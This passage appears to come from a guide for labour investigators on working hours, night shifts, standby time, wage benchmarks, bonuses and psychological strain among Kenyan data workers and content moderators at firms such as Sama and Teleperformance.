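Two records can also cover the same time. If Amina stays logged in during a meeting, adding the meeting to her login hours counts it twice. Marking every record on a single timeline for each day is safer than adding up totals from different systems.

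Some data workers have a second job, perhaps on a task platform in the evening. Those hours matter when assessing fatigue, but they are not overtime at the delivery centre. Each person gave only one answer about hours in the union's questionnaire, so if someone named two employers, it may be impossible to tell which job the answer describes.

Timestamps can be misleading, particularly on international projects. A client's system may use California time or Coordinated Universal Time, which is three hours behind Nairobi, and a night shift can appear under two dates. Comparing one logged task with a message sent at a known local time will usually show the time difference.

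A firm may pay September's overtime in October, and Sama's revised policy allows time off instead of money. An investigator should therefore check the following month's payslip and the leave record before calling an hour unpaid.

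## Round-the-clock shifts and availability outside agreed hours

A data worker can stay within a 45-hour week and still be unable to book a doctor's appointment, because the firm decides at short notice whether she works mornings or nights. An investigator therefore needs to record how long she works, when she works and when she has to be available.

### Why clients buy 24-hour coverage

People post on social media at all hours, so a platform that wants to remove violent videos quickly needs moderators at night. A night shift in Kenya also covers an American client's afternoon, when the client's staff are at work and can answer questions and refill the queue. In April, 10 p.m. in Nairobi is noon in California.

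Night work is less necessary for image labelling, since a street scene can usually be labelled the next morning. But an outsourcing firm may still add a night shift to meet a client's tight delivery date, or to process more data without buying more desks and computers. An auditor can check the response times in the client's contract. If the contract allows three days for each batch, the client probably didn't need a night shift.

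### How a firm can staff the clock

To keep one desk occupied for all 168 hours of the week, a firm needs 3.7 workers at 45 hours each, and more to cover leave and sickness. With only three workers per desk, each has to work 56 hours a week. That is within Kenya's limit of 116 hours in two weeks, but it leaves nobody to cover when someone falls ill. An investigator can do this calculation from a headcount before seeing any rosters.

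| Arrangement | How it works | Who carries the burden |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed shifts | The same people always work nights | Night staff, although they can plan ahead |
| Rotating shifts | Everyone takes turns | The whole team, whose sleeping hours keep changing |
| Standby | Staff stay reachable and work if called | Those on the list, who may get nothing for waiting |
| Open-ended availability | Management can demand any shift or hour | Every worker, even on days when nobody calls |

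With fixed or rotating shifts, the firm pays wages for every hour it covers. Standby and open-ended availability let it employ fewer spare staff, because workers keep their free time open in case the firm needs them.

Rotation spreads night work more evenly, but a student with daytime classes may prefer permanent nights. Fairwork's standard requires firms to let shift workers choose their shifts and to make reasonable adjustments for people with needs such as pregnancy, disability or caring for relatives.

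### What the recovered contracts allow

Tighanimine and colleagues write that Sama and Teleperformance both required staff to work in a "24/7 environment". The phrase is the researchers' description rather than a quoted clause, so an investigator should not cite it as contract wording.

The quoted clauses give employers broad control over working hours. Sama's moderators had to work "whichever shift he or she is assigned". At Teleperformance, supervisors assigned the shifts, and staff working "on real time basis" had their working time "regulated by their supervisors". "Real time" probably refers to live queues. If so, a supervisor could use the clause to keep staff late whenever a queue was long.

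Sama's shift clause alone only lets the firm decide when a moderator works her 45 hours. But the clause and the duty to work at other times "as may be necessary" together require open-ended availability. A worker could argue that stating only a weekly total doesn't meet the Employment Act's requirement that a written contract state the hours of work, although an employer might argue that it does.

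Both firms could also move workers. Teleperformance's management could send them to other places "from time to time". Sama's moderators had to travel "to such other places whether in or outside Kenya", and the firm could change their workplace if this was "reasonably necessary". The words "reasonably necessary" at least give workers a standard for challenging a move, which Teleperformance's wording does not.

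Sama's contract adds that such a move will not adversely affect the worker's employment terms. Tighanimine and colleagues see this clause as a way to rule out compensation in advance. A lawyer could instead read it as a promise to leave the worker no worse off, and ask the firm to pay her extra fares.

Workers' accounts suggest that managers used the power these clauses gave the firms. One moderator told Pidoux and colleagues about arbitrary schedule changes. In the contract study, moderators who stayed to clear the queue after public transport had stopped found the journey home difficult and unsafe, and some had been sent to another office without notice.

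The same five union members took part in both projects, so the two sets of accounts may overlap. Successive versions of a roster would show how often shifts changed, and building access records from two offices on the same morning would confirm an unannounced move.

In the union's questionnaire, 27 of 67 people combined home and office work. The files Sama sent its two former moderators included work-from-home rules and a "Homebase Declaration Form". Such documents may say whether a worker has to stay reachable at home, so an investigator should ask for them along with the contract.

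### A night shift at Sama in 2026

Grace, the long-serving Sama worker whom Arends interviewed, was on the night shift in April 2026. She got to the office at 10 p.m., checked in on a biometric device and switched on Zoho, the software Sama used to monitor attendance. Meta's system tracked her productivity and bathroom breaks until she logged off at 6 a.m.

Five such shifts add up to 40 hours, so a check on weekly hours would find no problem. Grace's account does not show whether she chose to work nights, when she learned her roster, how she travelled or whether Sama paid her extra.

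The biometric device, Zoho and the client's system each record a shift like hers. Comparing these records can reveal waiting time. When Meta emptied the queues around midnight in February, anyone on a 10 p.m. to 6 a.m. shift would have had up to six hours with nothing to do. Zoho should show whether they stayed, and Meta's records should show that no tasks arrived.

During Fairwork's 2025 assessment, Sama introduced a policy that keeps new mothers off night shifts for at least five months after maternity leave. Fairwork then gave the firm the point for safe working conditions. In explaining why, Fairwork mentions flexible shifts only for new mothers, so the point is poor evidence that other workers could choose their shifts.

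### When standby counts as working time

Standby time is time when a worker is not working but must be ready to start. In Kenya, the Labour Institutions Act covers time a worker is required to spend on the employer's premises, but the general wages order has no rule on standby at home.

Some Kenyan employers pay for availability. In a dismissal case reported by Kenya Law (2024), a witness said that an operations manager was "always on duty" and so entitled to an availability allowance. This was testimony about one senior post, not a ruling on standby, but a union could cite it in pay negotiations.

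The International Labour Organization's 1930 convention on hours in commerce and offices counts time when workers are at the employer's disposal as working hours. It binds only countries that have ratified it, and it doesn't specify how restricted a person waiting at home has to be for that time to count.

The EU's Court of Justice has developed a more detailed test. Time that a worker must spend at a workplace away from home, at the employer's disposal, automatically counts as working time, as Debrecen Sun's *A period of stand-by time according to a stand-by system* explains. Standby elsewhere counts in full only if the employer's constraints "very significantly affect" the worker's ability to manage her free time, according to the Court's *Press Release No 35/21* (2021). Difficulties caused by nature or by her own choices are not relevant.

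In *Matzak*, a firefighter on standby at home had to respond within eight minutes, and the Court held that all of his standby could count as working time. *Does stand by time count as working time* (Zhan, 2021) explains that the Court's 2021 rulings reversed the presumption in *Matzak*, so standby at home now counts in full only if the constraints are severe.

One of the 2021 cases, *RJ*, concerned a firefighter in Offenbach, Germany, who had to reach the town boundary within 20 minutes when called. Lewis Silkin's *When is time spent on call working time* reports that he had 126 standby periods in three years and responded to 20 calls. In the other, *D.J.*, a technician at mountain transmission centres in Slovenia had six hours of standby a day. He had to answer the telephone and be able to return within an hour, according to Crossland Solicitors' *Standby periods and 'working time'*. The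 Court left national judges to decide whether these constraints were severe enough for the standby to count as working time.

Even when standby counts as rest, an employer may not make it so long or so frequent that it endangers workers' health (ICLR, *DJ v Radiotelevizija Slovenija*, 2021). The Court also recognised the recurrent psychological burden of standby, which can stop people from recovering even when that burden is mild (Henderson, *ECJ clarifies when periods of standby are working time*, 2021).

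These rulings do not bind Kenyan courts, and they interpret a directive on working hours and rest, not pay. They are still useful for judging how much an arrangement restricts a worker.

If a worker's queue empties at midnight and her supervisor tells the team to stay at their desks until 6 a.m., all six hours are working time under the EU test. The result should be the same under Kenyan law if a wages order covers her job. Sama also promises, in its 2025 overtime policy, to pay for delays beyond a worker's control.

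Suppose a moderator has to stay reachable at home from 6 p.m. to 10 p.m. If she must open her laptop within ten minutes and the firm calls most evenings, she can hardly leave the house, and an EU court would probably count all four hours as working time. If she has two hours to respond and the firm calls once a month, the court would probably count only the time she spends working. In Kenya, she would have a good argument for being paid for the work itself, but any claim to be paid for waiting would have to rest on her contract.

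If she has to travel to the office, she can't rely on a long journey under the EU test when its length results from where she chose to live. She would have a better argument if the firm had moved her to a more distant office.

### Night work and health

The best recent evidence comes mainly from other occupations, particularly nursing. *The impact of night shift workload on nurses' depressive symptoms* cites a study by Chen and colleagues that followed people in the UK Biobank, a large health database. Shift workers with more than eight night shifts a month had a 40% higher risk of depression. Someone who works five nights a week passes eight in the second week of the month. The paper also cites a meta-analysis of earlier studies, in which night workers had a 43% higher risk of depression.

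*Associations Between Night Shifts and Comorbid Depressive–Anxiety Symptoms Among Chinese Nurses* compared nurses by how often they worked nights. Those who often worked nights had 1.76 times the odds of depressive symptoms (95% interval 1.31 to 2.38), 1.48 times the odds of anxiety symptoms and 2.13 times the odds of poor sleep. Odds ratios can make a difference in risk look larger than it is. For example, if 30% of nurses with few night shifts had depressive symptoms, an odds ratio of 1.76 would mean that about 43% of nurses with many night shifts had them.

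The study found no significant link between the number of night shifts and how long nurses slept. A survey that asks night workers only about hours of sleep could therefore miss the problem.

Years of shift work may matter as well as the number of night shifts. *Latent Class Analysis of Shift Work Patterns Among Nurses*, a study of 2,791 nurses, compared two groups who did shift work relatively rarely. The longer-serving group had about 1.55 times the other group's odds of anxiety. Age could explain part of the difference, and because the study measured everyone only once, it can't show whether the shifts came before the symptoms.

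The UK Biobank study followed people over time, so it gives better evidence on whether the shifts came before the depression, but its participants may still have differed in ways other than their shifts. Nurses also deal with emergencies and dying patients, while data workers spend the night at a screen, sometimes looking at disturbing material. The figures are a good reason to limit night shifts at a data-work centre, but not a basis for estimating how many of its staff have depression.

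Night work is different from unpredictable work. A moderator whose day shifts change every week may be unable to arrange childcare or regular sleep, even without ever working nights. Surveys of data workers should therefore record how many days' notice people had for each of their last five shifts, and count night shifts separately.

### Questions that decide a case

An investigator should record how much notice the worker got of each shift. Kenya's general wages order sets no notice period for rosters, so the contract and the firm's own policies matter most. The investigator should also compare the first version of a roster with the shifts people worked and note who asked for each change, because a swap between colleagues is very different from an order at 5 p.m. to work that night.

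Kenyan workers have some protection if they refuse to work extra hours without pay. Daniel Njuguna, a print supervisor at the banknote printer De La Rue, lost his job after he declined to work such hours. Judge Linnet Ndolo ruled that the order was itself unlawful and could not justify dismissal, as Pulse Live reports. Punishing an employee for refusing is also unlawful, according to Kenyans.co.ke's *Employment and Labour Relations Court Judge Linnet Ndolo Rules It’s Illegal*. But if a data worker on a three-month contract refuses, the firm may simply not renew it, and she then has to prove why.

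Kenya's Senate passed a bill that would have given employees a broader right to ignore work calls and emails after hours, but the National Assembly rejected it in March 2024, according to The Star's *MPs reject Senate Bill barring after work orders to employees* (2024).

Kenya's general wages order, as published by Kenya Law, sets no minimum gap between shifts and lets a worker save up as many as 14 weekly rest days by agreement. A worker who finishes at 10 p.m. and starts again at 6 a.m. has eight hours to travel home, eat, sleep and travel back. The EU's working time directive requires 11 hours of rest a day. The Kenyan order also allows a longer normal week for night work than for day work, which is hard to justify on health grounds.

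If a worker finishes after the last bus has gone, an investigator should ask whether the firm provided transport, repaid a taxi fare or left her to wait in the building. The firm may argue that the waiting time was not work because it didn't require her to stay. The employer in the H. Young overtime case made a similar argument and lost. A dated message ordering the team to finish the queue would help the worker.

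The general wages order provides an allowance to people who work away from their usual area. The allowance for an absence of six to twelve hours is five shillings, or about four US cents, and a move between two Nairobi offices may not qualify.

If the firm paid no night premium, that isn't necessarily a breach, because the general wages order doesn't require one. But Kenya Law's *The Labour Institutions (Building and Construction Industry) (Wages) Order* gives construction workers other than watchmen an extra 5% of their basic wage for night shifts, and a collective agreement published by WageIndicator pays 12 shillings for each hour between 6 p.m. and 6 a.m. For a shift like Grace's, the agreement's rate would come to 96 shillings, or about 74 US cents.

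Finally, the investigator should check whether the firm paid for waiting time. For waiting at the office, the investigator can compare attendance records with the task log and the payslip. For standby at home, the worker should keep a diary of each period that records the response time the firm demanded, the calls she received and anything she had to cancel. Applying the EU test to her case requires the response time and the number of calls.

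## Wages, bonuses and the living-wage test

In August 2025, Sama raised its lowest monthly salary in Kenya from 30,120 to 30,805 shillings, or about 238 US dollars, according to Fairwork. The new salary was well above the legal minimum for a cleaner in Nairobi, a little above the minimum for a clerk, and about a quarter below an independent estimate of a living wage in a smaller Kenyan town. Whether it counts as fair depends on the benchmark, so anyone judging it needs to state which one they are using.

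### Five yardsticks

| Yardstick | Question it answers | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Legal minimum | Is the employer breaking the law? | It may not cover the cost of living |
| Living wage | Can a worker's family live decently on this pay? | It depends on assumptions about the family |
| National average earnings | How does the worker compare with other earners in the country? | High salaries pull the average up |
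| Local pay for similar jobs | Does the firm pay less than its competitors? | The whole industry may pay badly |
| Client's price | How much of the client's money reaches the worker? | Firms usually keep the price secret |

Staff who earn more than the minimum wage can still have to borrow money to cover basic needs. Michael, one of the Sama workers Fairwork interviewed, said a recent pay rise had not kept up with the cost of living and that he was often in debt. Unpaid time on the bench may have added to his debts, so his account doesn't show that the monthly salary alone was too low. The salary floor rose by 2.3% in August.

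### The legal minimum depends on the job

Kenya sets minimum wages by occupation and area. WageIndicator's *Minimum Wage* (2026) lists the Nairobi rates that took effect in November 2024 and still applied in April 2026. The monthly minimum was 16,113.75 shillings for a general worker and 24,818.31 for a clerk or telephone operator. The general wages order published by Kenya Law requires employers that don't house their monthly staff to add 15% for housing, which brings the two minimums to about 18,531 and 28,541 shillings.

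The government then raised the rates by 12% from 1 May 2026. The Kenya Gazette's *The Regulation of Wages (General) (Amendment) Order, 2026* (2026) sets the clerk's rate at 27,796.51 shillings, or about 31,966 with housing. If Sama's floor was still 30,805 shillings and included housing, a worker on that floor who counted as a clerk earned about 1,160 shillings a month less than the new minimum.

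The new rates were published on 29 May but applied from the start of the month, so a payslip issued a few days earlier could have been correct at the time and still left the worker underpaid for May. Jivan (2026), of the accountancy firm Grant Thornton, advises employers to calculate the arrears.

The order doesn't mention data work, so the employer and the worker can disagree about which rate applies. A "junior clerk" does routine filing and accounts under supervision, and the 2026 minimum for that job is about 26,853 shillings with housing. The order doesn't define a general clerk. Fairwork confirmed that Sama's workers earned more than the legal minimum but did not name the occupation it used. WageIndicator considers data work not covered by any minimum wage, and compares data workers' pay with the minimum for similar jobs.

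The order also lists hourly rates, including 250.38 shillings for a clerk, which appear to be for people hired by the hour. Dividing a monthly salary by the hours worked and comparing the result with these rates would make many lawful salaries look illegal.

### How the Anker method works

The Global Living Wage Coalition, which publishes wage studies from many countries, defines a living wage as pay for a standard working week that covers a decent standard of living. That standard includes food, water, housing, education, healthcare, transport, clothing and a provision for unexpected events. The coalition uses the Anker method, which Richard and Martha Anker developed.

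The figures below come from the Global Living Wage Coalition's *Living Wage for Lake Naivasha, Kenya* (2025), a study of a flower-growing area north-west of Nairobi.

1. **Choose a typical family for the area.** For Naivasha, this is a family of five.
2. **Add up the cost of a basic but decent life for the whole family.** This comes to 56,762 shillings a month.
3. **Divide by the number of full-time workers in the family.** The study assumes an average of 1.69, because not every second adult has a full-time job. Each full-time worker therefore has to bring home about 33,587 shillings.
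4. **Add income tax and compulsory payroll deductions.** The result is a living wage of 40,655 shillings before deductions.

Gross salaries should be compared with the last figure, and take-home pay with the figure in step 3. Comparing take-home pay with 40,655 shillings would exaggerate the shortfall by about 7,000 shillings.

The estimate is less current than its date suggests. *Living Wage Update Report* (Guzmán Prudencio, Andersen and colleagues, 2025) takes a study from March 2014 and adjusts it for inflation and changes in payroll deductions. The total keeps up with prices, but families may now spend their money differently. A household that needs internet access for work, for instance, has a cost that mattered less in 2014.

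An employer that updates an old living-wage estimate itself can easily get it wrong. The Global Living Wage Coalition (2023) puts the 2014 family costs at 29,198 shillings and the living wage at 18,542. By 2025 family costs had risen by 94%, but the living wage had risen by 119% because deductions also grew. A firm that raised the 2014 living wage only in line with family costs would get about 36,000 shillings, over 4,000 too low.

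### Why Sama's version falls short

In 2023, Fairwork gave Sama its living-wage point because the firm promised to pay a wage calculated by the Anker method. In 2025, Fairwork withheld the point. Sama still described its calculation as based on that method but had left dependants out of the food costs. Fairwork notes that food is usually the largest expense for a low-income household.

The Naivasha figures illustrate how much this can matter. Suppose food makes up 40% of the family's costs, or 22,705 shillings, and each of the five people eats an equal share. If the firm counts only the worker's own food and leaves the other costs unchanged, the take-home pay each worker needs falls from 33,587 to about 24,690 shillings, a drop of roughly a quarter. The 40% is an assumption, and Fairwork did not publish Sama's full calculation, so the example shows only the likely scale of the effect.

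A figure that leaves out part of the family's food is not a living wage as the coalition defines it, even if much of an employer's workforce is young and childless. The average age in WageIndicator's 2026 survey of Kenyan data workers was about 27. Some of them may well manage on less than a family needs, but others support parents or siblings, and a firm can't sensibly pay a lower rate to people without children. In *Living Wages, Living Income, Living Tariff Worldwide*, Guzi, Amanquarnor and colleagues (2026) also publish a figure for a single person, but only to explain their calculation, and they advise against using it as a benchmark.

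The family assumption can also make a living wage too low for some workers. In Naivasha, someone with three children and a partner without a job would have to take home the full 56,762 shillings.

### An estimate for Nairobi

The Global Living Wage Coalition lists two Anker studies for Kenya, and neither covers Nairobi. One of them, *Living Wage for Rural Kericho, Kenya* (2025), gives a living wage of 34,604 shillings. Even this rural figure is higher than Sama's minimum pay for staff in Nairobi.

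Guzi and colleagues give a "Living Tariff" for Nairobi of 326.07 shillings an hour, which is what a self-employed person with a typical family would need to earn, before the cost of any work equipment. At 45 hours a week, or 195 hours a month, it comes to about 63,600 shillings a month. An employee needs less, because the tariff includes the social contributions that an employer would normally pay.

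A living wage for an employee in Nairobi is therefore probably between 40,655 and 63,600 shillings a month. The range is wide because the two organisations use different methods and the lower figure comes from a smaller, presumably cheaper place. Sama's floor is well below even the lower figure, so it isn't a living wage by either estimate. If a salary falls within the range, such as 50,000 shillings, an auditor should look for a proper study of Nairobi.

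### How the verdict changes

The table compares Sama's August 2025 floor with each benchmark. The legal minimums include the 15% for housing, and the comparison assumes that Sama's floor does too.

| Benchmark | Shillings a month | Sama's floor of 30,805 |
|---|---|---|
| Legal minimum for a general worker, August 2025 | 18,531 | 66% above |
| Legal minimum for a clerk, August 2025 | 28,541 | 8% above |
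| Legal minimum for a clerk, May 2026 | 31,966 | 4% below |
| Living wage, rural Kericho, 2025 | 34,604 | 11% below |
| Living wage, Lake Naivasha, 2025 | 40,655 | 24% below |
| Living Tariff, Nairobi, for 195 hours | 63,584 | 52% below |
| National average earnings | About 76,200 | 60% below |

Pidoux and colleagues give the national average salary as 590 dollars a month, but only as context. It is a poor benchmark for an entry-level salary because the earnings of managers, doctors and bankers raise it. It is more useful for judging claims that data work offers young people a path into well-paid technology jobs.

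Pay for similar jobs is harder to use because someone has to decide which jobs are similar. If a firm calls its moderators customer service representatives, it will probably compare them with call-centre staff. A moderator who has to judge political posts in several languages might choose a better-paid comparison, such as translators. The choice of occupation also matters a great deal within the wages order, where the 2026 minimum for a cashier, with housing, is about 46,833 shillings. An auditor should compare the tasks and required skills before collecting payslips and job advertisements from other employers.

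A firm whose lowest salary is 30,805 shillings could pay that amount to ten people or a thousand, so calculating the share of staff below the living wage requires payroll data.

### Pay in the recovered contracts

The contract papers that Tighanimine and colleagues obtained give monthly salaries for four former moderators. The two from Teleperformance earned 30,000 and 36,000 shillings, both "inclusive of house allowance". The two from Sama each earned 40,000 shillings plus a 20,000-shilling allowance.

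The Teleperformance workers' pay was "inclusive", so they could not expect housing money on top of it. 30,000 shillings equals a basic wage of about 26,087 plus 15% for housing. That would have met the clerk's minimum of November 2024, and earlier minimums are unlikely to have been higher. Both salaries are below the 2025 living wage for Naivasha, but the workers signed their contracts earlier, when prices were probably lower. A fair test would use the living-wage estimate for the year of each contract.

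Sama's total of 60,000 shillings is nearly twice the minimum it set in 2025, but the firm didn't necessarily cut its pay. The two moderators were probably foreign nationals, and the allowance may have been for living away from home. If so, Kenyan colleagues who did the same work may have received only the 40,000.

Under the rules of Guzi and colleagues, a regular cash allowance counts towards a living wage if the amount is fixed and agreed in advance and the worker can spend it freely. When an auditor assesses a whole group, every member must also receive it. The 20,000-shilling allowance could therefore count for these two moderators, but not for a team in which only foreigners received it.

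### What workers reported in surveys

Pidoux and colleagues asked about monthly pay in US dollars, and 58 people answered.

| Monthly pay | Workers |
|---|---|
| Less than $100 | 5 |
| $100–250 | 8 |
| $251–500 | 34 |
| $501–1,000 | 9 |
| Preferred not to say | 2 |

Pidoux and colleagues report that 42 of 58 people (72.4%) earned 500 dollars or less, but that total leaves out the five who earned under 100 dollars. Including them raises the figure to 47 of 58 (81%), or 84% of the 56 who disclosed their pay.

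All nine people who earned more than 500 dollars had worked at Sama, but so had many of the lowest earners. At Majorel, seven of the eight who answered earned 251 to 500 dollars. A full-time salary under 100 dollars, or about 12,900 shillings at the 2025 exchange rate, would be below even a cleaner's legal minimum wage in Nairobi. Some of the five people who reported earning that little may have worked part-time or for only part of a month, but an investigator with access to the respondents should ask for their payslips.

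Low pay was the most common complaint in the questionnaire, chosen by 56 of 63 people.

Asking for pay in dollars caused another problem. Tighanimine and colleagues convert 36,000 shillings to about 230 dollars, which falls in the 100 to 250 dollar band. At the exchange rate Fairwork used in 2025, the same salary is about 279 dollars and falls in the next band up. So two workers on identical pay could give different answers because they left the job in different years. A survey should ask for the amount in local currency, the month it refers to, and whether it is before or after deductions.

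In WageIndicator's 2026 survey of 57 data workers, women had earned an average of 21,850 shillings in the previous month and men 26,107. These figures cover only earnings from each person's main platform or outsourcing firm, so they leave out second jobs.

The women earned 16% less than the men on average, but WageIndicator did not adjust for hours worked. If the men had worked 195 hours and the women 163, both groups would have earned about 134 shillings an hour. Joan Kinyua, president of the Data Labelers Association, says women can earn much less than men for high-quality work, but the survey results neither confirm this nor rule it out.

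WageIndicator also compared hourly earnings with the legal minimum for similar jobs and with the Living Tariff. About 94% of the women but only 72% of the men earned at least the legal minimum, while two in ten men and no women reached the Living Tariff. Men's pay apparently varied more, with more of them at both the bottom and the top. WageIndicator mentions a few men with unusually high earnings, who would have raised the male average.

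The survey results came out on 5 June, a week after the government published the new minimum wages. WageIndicator probably used the old rates, in which case fewer people would pass the test today.

### From a monthly salary to an hourly wage

A monthly salary figure doesn't show unpaid hours or unpaid months. For example, a hypothetical worker earns Sama's floor of 30,805 shillings a month on a contract for 45 hours a week.

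For 195 hours a month, her hourly pay is 30,805 ÷ 195, or about 158 shillings.

Now suppose she spends five more hours a week on rework and meetings that the firm doesn't pay for. She works about 217 hours a month for the same salary, so her hourly pay falls to about 142 shillings. The unpaid time is worth about 3,420 shillings a month at her normal rate, or about 5,130 at the overtime rate of one and a half times normal pay.

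Suppose she also spends two months of the year on the bench. She receives ten salaries instead of twelve, so her average monthly income is 30,805 × 10 ÷ 12, or about 25,670 shillings.

| Situation | Average monthly income | Pay per hour worked |
|---|---|---|
| Paid for all hours, all year | 30,805 | 158 |
| Five unpaid hours a week | 30,805 | 142 |
| Two unpaid months a year | 25,670 | 158 |
| Both | 25,670 | 142 |

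Time on the bench lowers her income without changing her hourly pay, while unpaid hours lower her hourly pay without changing her income. An auditor who calculates only one of these figures can miss one of the effects. Over the year, she earns 63% of the Naivasha living wage, although the pay on every payslip is 76% of it.

Five unpaid hours a week is a plausible assumption for Sama but not a measured average. Women in WageIndicator's survey reported a similar amount, about 20 unpaid hours a month, but that survey included self-employed people who spend time looking for tasks.

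### Bonuses with targets the contract does not state

Teleperformance and Sama both offered bonuses of up to 20% of monthly gross salary, conditional on the "achievement of set targets". Tighanimine and colleagues found that the contracts did not specify the targets.

The Teleperformance worker on 30,000 shillings a month could earn a monthly bonus of up to 6,000. A recruiter could describe the job as paying "up to 36,000", which the other Teleperformance worker was guaranteed. If the first worker earned the full bonus in four months of the year and no bonus in the other eight, her pay would average 32,000 shillings a month.

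The bonus can also change the result of a living-wage test. The colleague on 36,000 shillings has a basic salary well below the 2025 figure for Naivasha, but the full bonus would bring her pay to 43,200, which is above it. Guzi and colleagues recommend comparing basic pay, and leave out overtime and night-shift premiums because a living wage should come from normal hours. They accept an individual performance bonus only if it is a fixed amount that the employer has promised to all workers in advance, so the bonuses in these contracts would not qualify.

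Targets change with each project, so a firm may have a good reason to leave them out of a contract. It could still give workers a written target before the month begins and a bonus calculation at the end. Without these, a worker can't tell whether she missed the target or the firm made a mistake.

Such systems can be confusing. One Sama moderator's annual salary review gave a performance rating of 0 and a pay rise of 1,400 shillings, or 3.5% of the basic salary. The moderator had no way of knowing whether the zero meant that nobody had entered a rating, or whether the rise had gone to all staff.

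To find out how a bonus works in practice, an investigator should collect a year of payslips from several members of one team, along with their scores and any messages about targets. If almost everyone receives nearly the full amount each month, the bonus is close to ordinary pay, although the firm can still withdraw it. If few people ever receive it, the advertised salary is misleading. The records may show that the firm raised the target whenever too many people reached it.

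### What the client pays

Pidoux and colleagues cite a *Time* investigation that found Sama's Kenyan workers earned less than $2 an hour for classifying disturbing material used to train ChatGPT. Sama's 2025 pay floor works out at about $1.22 an hour. These figures don't show whether Sama kept too much of the money or the client paid too little, because they don't include the price the client paid Sama.

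If the client pays by the item, the price first has to be converted into an hourly amount. In an invented example, a client pays 10 shillings per labelled image and a worker labels 80 images an hour, so the firm receives 800 shillings per hour of labelling. A worker on Sama's minimum wage rate would get 158 shillings of that, or about 20%.

The firm has to use the other 642 shillings to pay for supervisors, quality checks, offices, computers, employer's contributions and staff time it can't bill to the client before it makes any profit. If the client rejects some of the images and refuses to pay for them, the firm receives less than 800 shillings.

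In the same example, raising the monthly salary from 30,805 to 40,655 shillings would cost the firm another 9,850 shillings a month, or about 51 an hour. That is 6% of the client's price, before extra payroll costs. If the firm can bill only 150 of the worker's 195 hours, the increase is about 66 shillings per billed hour, or 8% of the price. A firm that says it can't afford this should be able to show how it spends the rest of the client's payment.

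If the client pays 200 shillings an hour, the same rise would cost at least a quarter of that. The firm probably could not raise wages much by itself, and a client that expects its suppliers to pay a living wage would have to pay more for the work.

To repeat this calculation for a real project, an auditor needs the client contract, the invoices, the hours billed and the payroll for the same months. If the firm objects that its prices are a trade secret, an independent accountant could examine the documents and report only the share of the client's payment that went to workers.

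## Psychological strain from content, workload and job insecurity

If an investigator records that data workers are stressed but not why, the employer won't know what to change. Better pay can help a worker who lies awake worrying about rent, but not one kept awake by a video she had to review.

| Cause of strain | Example | Main remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Disturbing material | A moderator reviews videos of murders | Fewer hours on such material, and treatment |
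| High demands with little control | An annotator has a target she can't meet or question | Lower targets, and a say over pace and breaks |
| Fear of losing the job | A worker doesn't know if she will have work next month | Longer contracts, and early notice of renewal |

The causes of strain can also reinforce one another. If a moderator takes a long time to judge a violent post, her score may fall, and with a low score she may not get another contract.

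### Secondary trauma and job strain

Secondary traumatic stress is a reaction to other people's suffering that someone encounters through work. A moderator may have unwanted memories of an image, avoid reminders of it and feel constantly on edge. Police officers and social workers can also develop secondary traumatic stress.

Some people develop post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD). The American Psychiatric Association's diagnostic manual accepts images on a screen as a possible cause only if the person viewed them for work, as Gauthier, Ali and colleagues explain in *I've Seen Enough* (2025). They cite an estimate that about 4% of people exposed to a potentially traumatic event develop PTSD. That figure covers traumatic events in general, and a moderator may see hundreds of disturbing items in a day.

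Job strain is the combination of high demands and little power to decide how to meet them. A moderator who has seconds for each item, a strict accuracy target and no way to pause the queue faces high demands with little control. According to the job-strain model, she will suffer more than someone equally busy who can decide when to stop. The model applies just as well to an annotator who labels photographs of crops. Gauthier and colleagues note that job strain is one of the strongest predictors of depressive symptoms across occupations.

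### What Kenyan workers report

Of the 63 people who answered the question about challenges in the union's questionnaire, 54 chose high emotional stress and 47 chose a lack of psychological support. Pidoux and colleagues found that stress was common among people from both main employers (83% for Sama and 73% for Majorel). The answers, mostly from former moderators, don't show how severe the stress was or what caused it.

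Six in ten respondents to WageIndicator's 2026 survey found their work mentally exhausting. During that year's mass layoffs, nine in ten were worried about their future, including everyone aged 30 or over. Exhaustion was more common among people with very insecure jobs. The insecurity itself may have exhausted them, but people who juggle several badly paid jobs are also likely to be both insecure and tired. Edwin Mwaura, an experienced annotator, said some workers had back pain from sitting for 16 or 18 hours a day.

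### The medical reports in the Nairobi lawsuit

On 4 December 2024, lawyers for former Facebook moderators, who had worked for Sama between 2019 and 2023, filed medical reports with the labour court in Nairobi. Dr Ian Kanyanya, head of mental health services at Kenyatta National Hospital, had assessed 144 volunteers from among the 185 claimants and classed 81% of those he assessed as having severe PTSD (Stockwell, 2024, *Facebook inflicted 'lifelong trauma' on Kenyan content moderators, campaigners say*). One moderator described nightmares, flashbacks and waking in cold sweats.

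The Citizen's *PTSD, depression and anxiety* quotes an affidavit in which Kanyanya said many former moderators were "still in a precarious emotional state" about a year after they stopped the work.

The 81% doesn't apply to all Facebook moderators, because people with symptoms had more reason to join the lawsuit and volunteer for an assessment. If none of the other 41 claimants had severe PTSD, the rate among claimants would be 63%. Foxglove, a British non-profit that supports the case, says Sama made 260 moderators redundant in 2023. If those 260 included all the claimants and nobody else had severe PTSD, the rate among them would be 45%. The workforce over the whole four years was probably larger, which would make the minimum rate lower. If the diagnoses are right, well over a hundred people from one office became seriously ill.

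Stockwell doesn't report which interview or questionnaire Kanyanya used, and there was no comparison group. The moderators had also lost their jobs and were suing a former employer, which could have added to their distress. The assessments are strong evidence that many of the moderators needed treatment, but they can't show how much of the harm came from the content alone. Meta declined to comment on the reports because of the litigation.

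### Studies with validated questionnaires

Gauthier and colleagues recruited 166 moderators through outsourcing contractors in India, Colombia, Mexico and the Philippines and gave them several validated questionnaires (ones already tested, for example against clinical interviews). About 26% scored above the cut-off for probable PTSD and 48% above the one for depression. The paper's higher PTSD figure, 47.8%, covers only the 90 people who reported a qualifying traumatic event.

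The researchers also studied 45 people in the Seattle area, and this time trained interviewers also assessed everyone. The comparison group was data labellers and technology support staff who did not expect to see distressing material.

| Result | 19 moderators | 26 labellers and support staff |
|---|---|---|
| Probable PTSD, questionnaire | 26% | 15% |
| Current PTSD, interview | 5% (one person) | None |
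| Probable depression, questionnaire | 42% | 31% |
| Current mood disorder, interview | 16% (three people) | None |
| Moderate or severe physical symptoms, such as headaches | 89% | 50% |
| Hazardous drinking | 11% | 38% |

Five moderators had probable PTSD according to the questionnaire, but interviewers diagnosed only one. A questionnaire cut-off can include people whose symptoms don't meet all the criteria for the disorder, which an interviewer would check. Gauthier and colleagues compare their questionnaire results with PTSD rates of 0.2% to 8.4% in the general population. Those rates come from surveys that used diagnostic interviews, so the comparison probably exaggerates the difference.

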